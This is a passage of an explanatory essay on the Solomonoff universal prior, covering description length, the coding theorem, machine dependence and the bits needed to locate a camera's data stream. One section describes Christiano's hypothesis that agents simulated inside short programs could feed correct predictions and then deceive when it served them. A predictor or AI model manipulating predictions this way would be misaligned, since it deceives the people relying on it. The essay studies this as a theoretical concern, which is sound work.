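# Simplicity and importance in the universal prior: how description length weights agents and what they output

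## The universal prior and the question of what it favours

The universal prior is a probability distribution over strings of bits. Each program that a fixed computer can run has a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, and a string's probability is the total weight of the programs that produce it. Ray Solomonoff introduced the idea in 1964, so many writers call it the Solomonoff prior. It belongs to algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a single object by the length of its shortest description.

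Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, or how to predict from past observations. Bayes' rule supplies most of one, giving the probability of a hypothesis h after data D as P(D|h)P(h)/P(D). Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007) point out in *Algorithmic probability* that P(D|h) is often easy to work out, but the prior P(h), the probability of a hypothesis before any data, is hard. Solomonoff's answer combines two old maxims. The first, from Epicurus, is to keep every explanation that agrees with the observations, so every hypothesis needs a prior above zero. The second, Occam's razor, is to prefer the simplest of these explanations, so simpler hypotheses should get higher priors.

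A fair coin produces a string of one hundred 1s with probability 2^(-100), about 10^(-30), the same as any other string of that length. Yet hardly anyone who saw the string would think a coin had produced it, because a simple mechanism that prints 1s is a far better explanation. The universal prior quantifies this judgement by using coin tosses to choose the bits of a program rather than the bits of the output.

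### Machines and programs

A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite table of instructions and unlimited tape. A universal machine can imitate any other Turing machine if its input begins with a description of that machine, much as a Python interpreter can run any algorithm written in Python. A program is then a string of 0s and 1s on the input tape.

*Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) describes the usual layout, in which the machine has three tapes. The machine reads its input from the first tape, moving only from left to right, computes on the second and writes its output on the third. The program is the input the machine has read by the time it halts, and nothing on the tape marks where the program ends. If the machine halts after reading 010, it never reads the fourth bit, so neither 0100 nor 0101 can be a program. The set of programs is therefore prefix-free,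 which means that no program is the beginning of another.

Prefix-free programs have weights that behave like probabilities. If the input tape is filled with fair coin flips, the chance that it begins with a given program of length ℓ is 2^(-ℓ). The same tape cannot begin with two different programs, so these chances sum to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality). For instance, the four programs 0, 10, 110 and 111 have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which sum to 1, so no fifth program can be added.

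The arrangement requires some extra bits, because a universal machine has to detect where the description of the other machine stops and that machine's own input begins. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* describes one solution, which is to put the description's length first. With ordinary binary numerals, the five-bit description 10110 becomes 111 0 101 10110. The three 1s and the 0 indicate that a three-digit number follows, 101 gives the description's length as five bits, and the description itself comes last. This adds seven bits to a five-bit description, but the number of added bits grows slowly, reaching only 41 for a description of a million bits.

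### The definitions of m, K and M

For a finite string x, the discrete universal prior is

m(x) = Σ 2^(-ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p that output x and halt,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability* puts the same thing in terms of chance: m(x) is the probability that a stream of random bits begins with a program for x. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest such program. A string made of 32 repetitions of "01" has low complexity, since a few words describe it. Most strings of 64 bits have no description much shorter than themselves.

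The shortest program for x is one of the terms in the sum, so m(x) is at least 2^(-K(x)). Leonid Levin proved the harder converse in 1974: m(x) is never more than a constant factor above 2^(-K(x)). In logarithms to base 2,

-log m(x) = K(x) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a quantity that stays within a fixed bound whatever x may be. Up to that factor, then, the shortest program settles the probability of a string.

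A camera or a thermometer does not deliver a finished string, however. Its output keeps growing, and for growing sequences the theory uses a second function:

M(x) = Σ 2^(-ℓ(p)), summed over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x.

The machine here is monotone, meaning it can add to its output but never erase any of it, and a program may print forever. In *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, Troiani and Murfet (2026) call a program p minimal for x if the machine has read exactly p when it writes the last bit of x. This condition keeps the set of programs counted towards x prefix-free, so M(x) is again a probability, the chance that the output starts with x when coin flips fill the input tape.

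M is not quite an ordinary probability distribution. As *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* explains, some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) + M(x1) is less than M(x). Mathematicians call such a function a semimeasure. The difference is the weight M gives to the data stopping after x, and a standard rescaling removes the shortfall.

The programs in the sum need not describe deterministic processes. Troiani and Murfet separate programs that compute a fixed output from samplers, which read their own code first and then treat the rest of the input tape as a supply of random bits. A sampler with code of length ℓ that gives the data x a probability P(x) contributes 2^(-ℓ) × P(x). A hypothesis therefore pays once for its statement and again for whatever it leaves to chance: a sampler with 100 bits of code that gives the observed data a probability of 1/1,024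 ends up level with a deterministic program of 110 bits. Troiani and Murfet extend this to statistical models with continuous parameters. Under certain regularity conditions, they prove that

-log M(z) ≤ -log Z + O(1),

where Z is the probability that the model gives to the data z, averaged over its parameters. The constant depends on the model's description and not on the amount of data. Noise, then, does not shut a hypothesis out of the universal prior.

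### Prediction by striking out programs

The predicted probability that y follows the data x is M(xy)/M(x). *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* traces this ratio to Solomonoff's 1964 paper. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, an essay on the dispute covered in later sections, gives the example of predicting the next bit after 0101 by looking up the probabilities of 01010 and 01011 and rescaling them to sum to 1.

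Suppose, to make this concrete, that only three programs existed, with lengths of 3, 5 and 8 bits.

| Program | Weight | Output | Share at the start | Share after 0101 | Share after 01011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0000000… | 78.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0101010… | 19.5% | 88.9% | 0 |
| 8 bits | 1/256 | 0101111… | 2.4% | 11.1% | 100% |

The data 0101 rule out the 3-bit program, despite its large initial weight. The 5-bit and 8-bit programs both fit the data, with weights of 8/256 and 1/256. The 5-bit program outputs a 0 next and the 8-bit program outputs a 1, so the next bit is a 0 with probability 8/9. If the next bit is a 1, only the 8-bit program still fits, and it has all the remaining weight.

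The odds between the two programs that fitted 0101 were 8 to 1 before any data came in, and they were still 8 to 1 afterwards. Data can rule out a deterministic program, but they cannot change the odds between two that have both predicted every bit correctly. The odds between two explanations that agree on everything so far therefore depend only on their lengths in bits, however many observations have accumulated.

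### Bits as a unit of weight

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so a difference in length translates into odds. A ten-bit difference changes the weight by a factor of 1,024, twenty bits by about a million, and thirty by about a billion. Probabilities can also be converted into bits, so an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance corresponds to roughly ten bits.

The relative weight of two programs depends only on the difference in their lengths. A program of 1,000,000 bits is favoured over one of 1,000,010 bits by about a thousand to one, the same ratio as for programs of 10 and 20 bits. Any component that both programs share, such as a set of physical laws, cancels out of the comparison.

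The weights of programs that produce the same output also add. Sixteen programs of 14 bits have the combined weight of one program of 10 bits, so many longer programs can together rival one short one. For a finite string, Levin's theorem limits how much this can matter. The limit does not carry over as directly to hypotheses that assign probabilities to sequences. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* argues that weighting such a hypothesis by its shortest code gives a genuinely different prior from weighting it by the total probability of generating any of its codes.

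Running time, by contrast, does not affect weight, so a program that needs a trillion years to print its first bit has the same weight as a fast one of equal length. Levin also defined a complexity measure that penalises slow programs by adding the logarithm of their running time to their length, but neither m nor M contains such a term. A program can therefore compute a whole universe through billions of years without losing any weight.

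### What changes with the machine

All these lengths depend on the choice of universal machine. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each published in the 1960s, limits this dependence. For any two universal machines, there is a constant c such that, for every string x, the two values of K(x) differ by at most c bits.

The reason is that one machine can run an interpreter for the other. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* illustrates this with an imaginary version of Python in which the programmer must type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so the programmer can type each letter of "exec" ten times and then put an ordinary Python program in quotation marks. This adds about forty letters and a little punctuation, however long the program is.

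An additive constant of c bits in description length corresponds to a factor of 2^c in weight. Theorists who study ever longer strings can ignore this factor because it does not grow with the data, but anyone comparing two particular programs has to account for it. Suppose one explanation is 20 bits shorter than its rival on one machine, and the constant between that machine and another is 200 bits. The theorem then does not rule out that the rival could be the shorter one on the second machine. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* stresses that the constant can be large, so the relative weights that two versions of the prior give to the same programs can differ greatly.

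### An ideal that nobody can compute

No algorithm can calculate the universal prior. To find m(x), one would have to know which programs eventually halt with output x, and Alan Turing showed that no general method decides whether an arbitrary program halts. One can run all programs in parallel and add 2^(-ℓ) to a running total for each program of length ℓ that halts with output x. The total approaches m(x) from below, but one can never tell how much is still missing, because a program that has run for a million steps without halting may output x at the next. The function is therefore lower semicomputable but not computable, in the terms that *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) applies to M. Prediction is harder still because it needs a ratio of two such totals, which can rise or fall as both totals increase.

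Researchers still study the prior as an ideal. If some computable random process generates the data, the predictions of M converge on those of the true process with probability 1, and Hutter and colleagues call M in some sense the perfect universal predictor, "if only it were computable". Practical approximations exist, such as using ordinary file compressors to estimate K crudely, but Hutter cautions that their quality is hard to judge and that most of the theorems fail for them. The arguments in the following sections concern the ideal prior, and their conclusions may not hold for a computable substitute.

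### A camera and the programs that could explain it

Suppose someone uses M to predict the next bits in a stream recorded by a camera. Many programs fit the bits recorded so far. The intended generator is the one most people would call the true explanation. It contains the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, and it simulates the universe forward from that state. It also contains a pointer to the camera's location in the simulated universe and an output rule that converts the state of the camera's sensor into bits.

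Simulating an entire universe may well take a shorter description than simulating part of it, though it may seem an extravagant way to predict one camera. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers a similar case, predicting what a certain person will type next, and compares simulating the person's surroundings, the Earth, and the entire universe from the beginning. The universe may be the shortest to describe because its initial conditions are simpler than those of a planet with a history behind it. The complicated part is picking out the typing from the simulation, and the same is true of the camera's output.

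The intended generator competes with short programs that compute universes in which agents with preferences arise. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few lines of rules, shows how much structure a short program can produce. Agents in one of these computed universes might work out that someone elsewhere relies on the universal prior, and might make their universe output the camera's bits correctly until a false prediction would serve them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considered this possibility in 2016 and thought such programs probably outweigh the intended generator wherever people use the prior for important decisions.

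That last condition introduces importance, which here means how much someone would gain by influencing the predictions made about a data stream. One camera may guide trades worth billions while another of the same make is pointed at a hedge. The formula for M has no term for this difference, so importance can affect the weights only through the contents of some program, such as one whose simulated agents look for streams worth influencing.

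The exchanges that followed Christiano's essay were about whether it does so to any great extent. Is "a stream on which someone stakes a great deal" a short description that narrows the candidates, or does it take as many bits to spell out as the camera? Why do processes with long descriptions carry so little weight, when there are so many more of them than of short ones? And if simplicity and importance favour different programs, which determines where the weight falls?

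## Why processes that need many bits carry little weight

The claim that complex processes carry little weight can mean three things. The first is that any single long program has a low prior weight, which is true and has a short proof. The second is that complex processes seldom occur in the world, but bacterial genomes are both complex and common. The third is that complex processes are rare even taken together, which does not follow from the low weight of each one, because there are so many of them.

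Pierre-Simon Laplace explained why a hundred heads in a row seem extraordinary by distinguishing one outcome from a class of outcomes. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (Gács, 2021) quotes his explanation that sequences with an order people easily notice are few, while irregular ones are incomparably more numerous. Each irregular sequence is exactly as improbable as a hundred heads, but a fair coin nearly always produces some irregular sequence.

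### The weight of a single program

A program's weight halves with each added bit, and Kraft's inequality limits the total weight to 1. Gács's notes prove the inequality with intervals. Each program gets the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits after the point begin with that program. For example, the program 0 gets the lower half, and 10 gets the interval from 1/2 to 3/4. A program of length ℓ fixes the first ℓ digits, so its interval has length 2^(-ℓ), which is also its weight. If two intervals overlapped, some number's digits would begin with both programs, so one program would be the beginning of the other, which a prefix-free set does not allow. The intervals therefore don't overlap, and their lengths add up to at most 1.

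Suppose the shortest program on some machine has s bits. The total weight of all programs is then at least 2^(-s) and at most 1, so a program of ℓ bits has a share of the total between 2^(-ℓ) and 2^(-(ℓ-s)). If s is 10, a program of 1,000 bits has a share of at most 2^(-990).

Conversely, for any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, some prefix-free code has exactly those lengths. The inequality limits how many codewords can be short. A one-bit program uses up half the interval, and a machine's designer can shorten the descriptions of some things only by leaving less room for the rest.

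The proof fails without the prefix-free condition. If every binary string were a program, the 2^n strings of each length n would have a combined weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Chaitin needed ten years to get this right, according to *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (2023). *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states that a special end-of-program symbol also works if the machine rejects strings that continue past it. If the machine accepts those longer strings as further programs, the sum may exceed 1.

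*On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* also disputes that the sum is a probability. Whatever probabilities one assigns to finite strings, the chance of drawing a halting program is smaller than the sum. This objection applies when one draws a complete program. In *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega*, Barmpalias (2017) instead flips a coin each time the running machine needs another bit, and the sum is then the probability that the machine halts.

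### Why any prior has to favour some hypotheses

Any prior over an infinite list of hypotheses must give all but finitely many of them weights below any given positive threshold, whether or not the prior depends on program length. At most 1/w hypotheses can have weight w or more, because the total would otherwise exceed 1. For example, no more than a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of at least 1/1,000. The hypotheses in an infinite list therefore cannot all have the same positive weight.

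For any positive weight w, only finitely many hypotheses weigh w or more, so their descriptions have a maximum length. Any hypothesis with a longer description weighs less than w. In this sense, every prior eventually disfavours long descriptions, whatever language they are written in.

The argument doesn't determine which hypotheses get the most weight. A prior could give half its weight to a hypothesis of one million bits, a quarter to another of two million, and divide the rest among all the others without breaking the 1/w limit. The argument also doesn't determine how fast the weights eventually fall.

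Another result in Gács's notes restricts this freedom. If μ is a computable prior that gives x the weight μ(x), then

K(x) ≤ log(1/μ(x)) + K(μ) + c,

where K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ, and c is a constant. Anyone who has a program for μ can construct a code in which x has a codeword of about log(1/μ(x)) bits, so the program and the codeword together describe x. Suppose that K(x) is a million bits and that μ gives x a weight of 1/2. The codeword then takes about one bit, so nearly all of the million bits must be in the program for μ. A prior that puts a complex hypothesis first more or less has to contain it.

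A prior with a short program therefore gives little weight to any hypothesis with high Kolmogorov complexity. This explains the pattern better than the 1/w limit alone, although that complexity is still defined relative to one chosen machine.

### Many long descriptions imply a short one

Under m, a string with no short program cannot get a large weight by having many long ones. This follows from the coding theorem, Levin's result that -log m(x) and K(x) differ by at most a constant. Gács remarks that this was not obvious in advance.

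The proof constructs the short description from the running totals that approach m(x) from below. For every power 2^(-k) that the total for x passes, it reserves an interval of length 2^(-k-1) for x between 0 and 1. The reservations for x total at most m(x), so the reservations for all strings fit between 0 and 1. The largest reservation for x is at least m(x)/4 long. It contains the interval of some binary string that is at least a quarter as long as the reservation, and this string becomes a codeword for x. The codeword's length is at most -log m(x) + 4. The universal machine can run a decoder for the code using a fixed number of additional bits, which proves the theorem.

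Long descriptions exist in enormous numbers. Gács shows that a string x has about 2^(n-K(x,n)) programs of length n, where K(x,n) is the complexity of x and n together. Suppose x has a complexity of 100 bits, and x together with the number 1,000 has a complexity of 110 bits. Then about 2^890 programs of 1,000 bits output x. Their combined weight is about 2^(-110), roughly a thousandth of the weight of the single 100-bit program.

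The matching equality fails for M, the version of the prior that applies to growing streams such as the camera's. Let Km(x) be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* recounts that Levin conjectured that Km(x) and -log M(x) would also differ by at most a constant, but Gács refuted this. According to *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Gács showed in 1983 that for every constant c, Km(x) exceeds -log M(x) by at least c bits for infinitely many strings x. Many long programs together can therefore add appreciably to the weight of a stream.

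The difference cannot be very large in proportion to the length of the shortest program. The same paper gives it an upper limit of 2 log Km(x) plus a constant. For a stream whose shortest program has a million bits, this is about 40 bits plus the constant. But 40 bits correspond to a factor of about a trillion in weight, so comparing two continuations of a stream by their shortest programs alone could lead to a wrong judgment about which is more probable. For almost every stream that a computable random process generates, the difference stays within a constant that depends on the stream, so the problem comes from exceptional cases.

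### One complex thing and all complex things

The coding theorem is about the programs for one fixed string. The answer is different for a whole class of strings, as a simple code for the positive integers shows. Each codeword is the integer written in binary, preceded by one fewer 0 than it has digits. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so its codeword is 00101. The leading zeros give the number of digits to read, so no codeword is the beginning of another. An integer with k+1 binary digits has a codeword of 2k+1 bits, and there are 2^k such integers.

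| Integers | How many | Bits in each codeword | Weight of each | Weight together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4 to 7 | 4 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 1,024 to 2,047 | 1,024 | 21 | 2^(-21) | 2^(-11) |
| 1,048,576 to 2,097,151 | 1,048,576 | 41 | 2^(-41) | 2^(-21) |

At k = 10, each integer has a weight of about one in two million, but all 1,024 together have a weight of one in 2,048. Each extra binary digit divides the weight of a single integer by four but the total weight of the class by only two.

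The class loses weight more slowly still in Fibonacci coding, which *Chaitin's Omega and an Algorithmic Phase Transition* (2019) uses as an example of a prefix-free set. Each codeword ends at its first pair of adjacent 1s. There are 4,181 codewords of 20 bits. Each has a weight of about one in a million, and together they have about 0.4% of the total weight. Each further bit halves the weight of a codeword but reduces the combined weight of all codewords of the same length by only about a fifth.

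Gács proves in his notes that a universal machine has 2^(n-K(n)) halting programs of length n, up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. Each has weight 2^(-n), so together they have weight about 2^(-K(n)). Apart from a constant, K(n) is at most log n + 2 log log n, which is about 17 bits for n = 1,000. If one ignores the constant, the 1,000-bit programs together have at least one part in 100,000 of the total weight, although a single one has about 10^(-301).

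The combined weight at each length must still tend to zero, because all lengths share a total of at most 1. *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt* gives the corresponding result for halting. On a universal machine with prefix-free programs, the share of N-bit strings that halt tends to zero as N grows, whereas on an ordinary universal machine it does not. The decline is uneven as well as slow, since K(n) depends on how easy n is to describe. A googol (1 followed by a hundred zeros) might take a few dozen bits to describe. The programs exactly a googol bits long would then together weigh about as much, up to a constant factor, as one program of a few dozen bits.

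Most of these long programs have no pattern. A typical one might consist of a short instruction to copy out a set number of bits, followed by those bits. Outputs show the same balance between one and many. Up to a constant factor, the patternless strings of a given length together weigh as much as the simplest string of that length. Barmpalias explains that 2^(-K(n)) is also, up to a constant factor, the probability that a universal machine running on coin flips outputs some string of length n. Most strings of length n have a complexity near n + K(n), so each weighs about 2^(-n-K(n)). There are nearly 2^n of them, so together they weigh about 2^(-K(n)). A string of n zeros also weighs about 2^(-K(n)), because only its length needs describing.

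This is compatible with a theorem in *The Outlier Theorem Revisited* (2022), though the two may seem to conflict. The theorem is that the combined weight of any set of strings is close to the weight of its heaviest member, unless the set is "exotic", meaning that it carries a great deal of information about which programs halt. For example, the string of n zeros has about the same weight as the set of all n-bit strings. Removing every string with a short program leaves a set whose weight is not concentrated in a single member. This set is exotic, because deciding which strings to remove takes a great deal of knowledge about halting. The theorem therefore does not make complex strings rare as a class, but it does mean that a class people can specify by ordinary means usually has a simple member about as heavy as the class itself.

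The distinction also matters for prediction. *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* describes an observer who has recorded a million apparently random flips of a quantum coin and wants to predict the next thousand. Physics gives every continuation the same probability, but the universal prior gives 1,000 heads a much higher probability than any particular patternless continuation. The essay presents this difference as a conflict.

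The conflict looks smaller when one adds up the probabilities of all the patternless continuations. Suppose a program needs 30 extra bits to stop copying random flips after the first million and print only heads. A run of 1000 heads then gets a probability of about one in a billion, while any particular patternless continuation of that length gets about 2^(-1000). But there are nearly 2^1000 patternless continuations, so together they have almost all the probability. The observer should therefore expect the flips to go on looking random, as physics also predicts. The essay acknowledges that the rule from physics is one of the computable hypotheses in the prior, so the prior's probabilities can never be lower than those of physics by more than a constant factor.

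### Complex processes that occur all the time

Something with low prior weight can still be common in the world. *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior* notes that anyone can download quantum coin flips and get a string whose prior probability is unimaginably close to zero. Every long run of flips gives such a string. But any particular run is unlikely ever to come up again, so it is a poor test of whether complex things can be common.

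A genome is a better example. The genome of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* has about 4.6 million letters from an alphabet of four, so describing it letter by letter takes roughly nine million bits. If no description were much shorter, its weight under m would be about 2^(-9,000,000). Yet a single cell that divides every twenty minutes has about a billion descendants after ten hours, and nearly all of them carry the same genome.

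These facts are compatible because m measures how hard a string is to describe, and a string that is hard to describe may be easy to copy. A description of a billion copies needs only the genome, the number one billion and a short instruction to repeat. Gács gives the example of a string with every bit doubled, which is twice as long as the original but has the same complexity up to a constant. In prediction, too, once the data contain one copy of the genome, a second copy takes only a few more bits to describe, so it is no longer improbable under the prior.

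A letter-by-letter description of a genome may also be far from the shortest one. A short program could simulate physics on a planet where life evolves, and the genome would appear in the simulation without being written into the program. The program would then need enough bits to locate one copy. Once a planet has life, complex organisms can be among the most common things on it. Complex processes can therefore have low prior weight and still be common or important, so anyone who claims that important processes must be simple needs an argument about importance.

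### Whether a short description deserves its weight

So far the weight 2^(-ℓ) has been an assumption, and philosophers dispute whether anything justifies it. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) reconstructs the usual defence, in order to reject it. The defence argues that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth, because predictors based on M favour continuations that compress well and Solomonoff proved in 1978 that these predictors are also reliable. Suppose a random process S generates the data, and an algorithm can approximate its probabilities from below, a property Sterkenburg calls effectiveness. Then the predictor's total expected error over the whole stream, relative to someone who knows S, is at most -log W(S) bits, where W(S) is the weight that the machine gives to S. If S has weight 2^(-100), the total expected error is at most 100 bits, however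 long the stream continues.

Sterkenburg's reply uses a theorem that Ian Wood, Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter published in 2013. The theorem shows that the predictors obtained from M by varying the universal machine are exactly the Bayesian predictors that give every effective process some positive weight, with weights that are themselves effective. The error limit of -log W(S) holds for any Bayesian predictor with a countable list of hypotheses, however it ranks them. In these terms, the defence amounts to the claim that predictors built on the assumption that the process is effective are reliable if it is, and that claim doesn't depend on simplicity. An effective prior that ranked some long programs above short ones would have the same kind of guarantee and give the same predictions as M does on some other machine.

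Simplicity depends on the choice of machine, and a suitable machine can make any given finite string as simple as one likes. In an extreme case from Gács's notes, for every string there is an optimal machine on which its complexity is zero, using the version of complexity that does not require prefix-free programs.

Defenders can try to exclude such contrived machines. Gács observes that limiting the size of a machine's instruction table also limits the constants by which description lengths can differ between machines. This rules out a machine with a long string built into it, but measuring a machine's size by its Turing table is itself a choice of language. Sterkenburg cites Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to define a version of the prior that does not depend on the machine. Müller concluded that nobody could remove the dependence completely. Solomonoff long regarded this dependence as a serious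 flaw and looked for an objective machine, but by 2009 he had accepted the choice of machine as a form of prior information.

The dependence matters less when differences in length are large. An additive constant of 200 bits might reverse a difference of 20 bits, but not one of 10,000. The larger the difference, the safer it is to claim that a process is too complex to matter.

Another common reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. Any two universal priors, once rescaled into ordinary probability distributions, assign probability zero to the same events. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 then implies that the priors' predictions almost surely converge. The standard reply to a different objection, that nobody can compute the prior, is to use a computable approximation. Each reply has some force, but it is hard to hold both.

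The difficulty comes from an argument that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior, an algorithm can compute the prior's predictions and generate an endless stream in which each new bit is one to which the prior gives a probability of no more than one half. The prior therefore gives the whole stream a probability of zero. Every computable approximation thus excludes some computable stream, and two approximations may exclude different ones. For example, a prior that treats every bit as a fair coin flip gives an endless run of 0s a probability of zero, while another computable prior may give it a probability of one. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not cover such a pair. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have proved that at least one prior in the pair must give a positive probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

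A defender therefore faces a dilemma. The ideal prior converges but nobody can use it, while a computable approximation's dependence on the machine and the method of approximation may never disappear. Requiring all acceptable approximations to agree about what is impossible would make them all exclude some computable stream from the start, and the prior was meant to exclude none. If approximations are instead only tools for estimating the ideal prior, which remains the reasoner's real one, it is unclear what would make it true that a physical reasoner has a prior nobody can compute. Subjective Bayesians, who think a prior expresses a person's own assumptions, can accept the dilemma fairly comfortably, but they give up the claim that the universal prior is objective.

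Sterkenburg still sees a use for the theory. He finds little reason to assume that the processes in the world are effective, but he finds it natural to require that any prediction method people could design be effective. Under that restriction, one can prove that a predictor based on M will eventually do as well as any other. This is a reason to rely on the prior over a long stream, but not to trust the shorter of two programs that have both predicted every bit correctly so far.

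## What it costs to single out one data stream

A short program may simulate the universe around the camera, but locating the camera's data stream in that universe takes more bits, just as locating a genome on a simulated planet does.

Tegmark (1996), in *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?*, uses the Mandelbrot set as an example of something that looks complex but has a short description. The set contains every complex number c for which z stays bounded when we start from z = 0 and repeatedly replace z with z² + c. A program of a few lines can draw the whole set, but describing one small patch of the image also requires the patch's coordinates, and a smaller patch needs more digits.

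A collection can take fewer bits to describe than one of its members. A short program lists every string of a million bits, while nearly every string on the list takes about a million bits to describe. Tegmark argues that the universe may be like this list. Tiny quantum differences in the early universe grew through chaotic processes such as gravitational clumping, so Earth forms in one place in one branch of the quantum state and a metre further north in another. If all the branches persist, describing the whole state takes no more bits than describing the laws and the starting state, but describing a single branch may take an enormous number. In his example, a physicist measures the spins of n silver atoms. Each of the 2^n possible results occurs in some branch, and specifying the results recorded by the physicist in one branch takes n bits.

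Tegmark accepts that the argument fails if each measurement leaves only one outcome, because every random result then adds a bit to the description of the universe. This matters less for predicting what a camera records. If the camera films the sheet of results, a program has to supply the n bits either way, as random outcomes if only one outcome remains, or as part of the pointer if all of them occur. *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, a reply to Tegmark, questions whether physics deals with the information in the whole state rather than only with what people perceive in a single branch, which is also all that a camera records.

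### The four parts of the total

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, proposes comparing theories by adding the length of the program that generates the universe to the length of a second program that extracts the observations from it, and preferring the theory with the smallest sum. Hutter also uses a video camera as his observer.

Without the second program, a useless theory would rank first. A tiny program can write the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one endless string. This string contains every finite pattern, including a complete film of our universe if that film is finite. But finding the film requires its position in the string, which takes about as many bits to specify as the film itself.

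The cost of the intended generator can be divided further. Let L be the laws of physics, S the starting conditions, P the pointer and R the output rule. The total is then

K(L) + K(S | L) + K(P | L, S) + K(R | L, S, P),

where K(b | a) is the length of the shortest program that outputs b when it has a as free input. Each later part can make use of the earlier ones. For example, a pointer can use coordinates without defining space, because the laws already do so.

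A machine can run the four shortest programs one after another, since prefix-free programs need no markers between them. The shortest program for all four parts together is therefore longer than the sum of their lengths by at most a constant. It can be somewhat shorter, because a later program may use the code for an earlier part as well as the part itself. If each later program in the sum also has access to that code, the two lengths agree up to a constant. If the universe has random events, the description also needs bits to specify the outcomes that affect the data.

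A change of theory can shorten one part of a description and lengthen another. In Hutter's example, a model with the Sun at the centre has simpler laws than one with the Earth at the centre, but its output rule must convert the positions of the planets into what an astronomer on Earth sees. If both models fit the data perfectly, the Sun-centred one is better only if its laws are shorter by more bits than the conversion adds.

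### One sensor on one planet

Hutter estimates how many bits it takes to locate an observer. A program could sort all the stars that have ever existed by date of formation and give the Sun's position. It could then number the planets and the people on Earth, and identifying one person among seven billion would take 33 bits. The table adapts his estimate to a camera, using assumed values for the number of cameras and the range of starting times.

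| What the pointer selects | Candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun among all stars so far | 3 × 10^22 | 75 |
| Earth among the planets | 8 | 3 |
| One camera on Earth | 10^10 | 33 |
| The second when recording starts, within one century | 3 × 10^9 | 32 |

The total of 143 bits corresponds to a factor of about 10^43 in weight. This total leaves out the instructions for recognising a star, a planet or a camera in the raw state of a simulated universe. Coordinates avoid these concepts, but specifying one cubic millimetre of the observable universe and one millisecond of its history takes about 370 bits. The Earth also moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so the camera would leave that cubic millimetre almost at once. The pointer would therefore have to describe the camera's path as well, or include a rule for following it.

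The output rule adds further length to the description because it has to specify which physical quantities in the sensor to read, the order of the pixels and how brightness becomes bits. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, an essay on reasoning by agents who are part of the world they study, uses the term "bridge rules" for the instructions that locate an observer and translate physics into observations. According to the essay, these rules make a hypothesis considerably longer.

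Whether it takes far more bits to specify "this sensor on this planet" than "this universe" depends on how simple the laws are. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four states can run universes rich enough for life. A four-state machine with two symbols has eight instructions of about four bits each, so the whole table takes about 32 bits. In a universe that simple, a 143-bit pointer would be several times as long as the description of the laws.

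Hutter's estimate for known physics is much higher. He guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 160,000 bits, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. Even 16,000 bits is more than a hundred times the number of bits the table gives for location. Hutter calls these numbers a quick rule-of-thumb guess, and they are based on physics as people now write it, which may be far from the shortest form. Still, his figures imply that the common assumption holds only if the laws are much simpler or the output rule is very long.

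The pointer matters even if the laws take more bits to specify. Programs that predict the camera by simulating our universe all need the same laws, so their weights differ only because of their pointers and output rules.

### One place among N

Suppose a simulated universe has N places from which a program could read data, and none is easier to describe than the rest. With eight places, the labels 000 to 111 are enough, so a pointer to one of them takes three bits. In general, a pointer takes log₂ N bits, rounded up.

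No other labelling can do better for all the places at once. If N prefix-free pointers have equal weight, each has a weight of at most 1/N, so each must be at least log N bits long. Picking out one place in 10^24 takes about 80 bits, because 2^80 is about 1.2 × 10^24.

Now suppose that n of the N places produce exactly the same stream. Each has its own pointer of log N bits, and their weights add up to

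n × 2^(-log N) = n/N = 2^(-log(N/n)).

If a data stream appears at n of N places, the pointers to its copies together have the same weight as a single pointer of log(N/n) bits. With 10^24 places, a thousand copies reduce the effective length from about 80 bits to 70, and a million reduce it to 60. Doubling the number of copies reduces it by one more bit, although no individual pointer gets shorter.

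The same count can be used to predict the next observation when the copies diverge. If a thousand cameras have recorded identical data and 900 of them will record a 1 next, these programs together give a 1 a probability of 90%.

An infinite universe has infinitely many places, so they cannot share the weight equally. The number of bits needed to specify a place grows with its position in some ordering. For example, a typical moment whose step number has 56 decimal digits takes about 185 bits to specify, plus a few more to indicate where the number ends. Later moments get less and less weight, so the total stays finite.

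### Places with short names

The log N rule fails when some places are easier to describe than others. In a cellular automaton like the Game of Life that starts with a single cell switched on, "the cell that was on at the start" is a short description however large the grid becomes. If that description takes 10 bits, the cell has about 10^21 times the weight of a cell that needs 80 bits.

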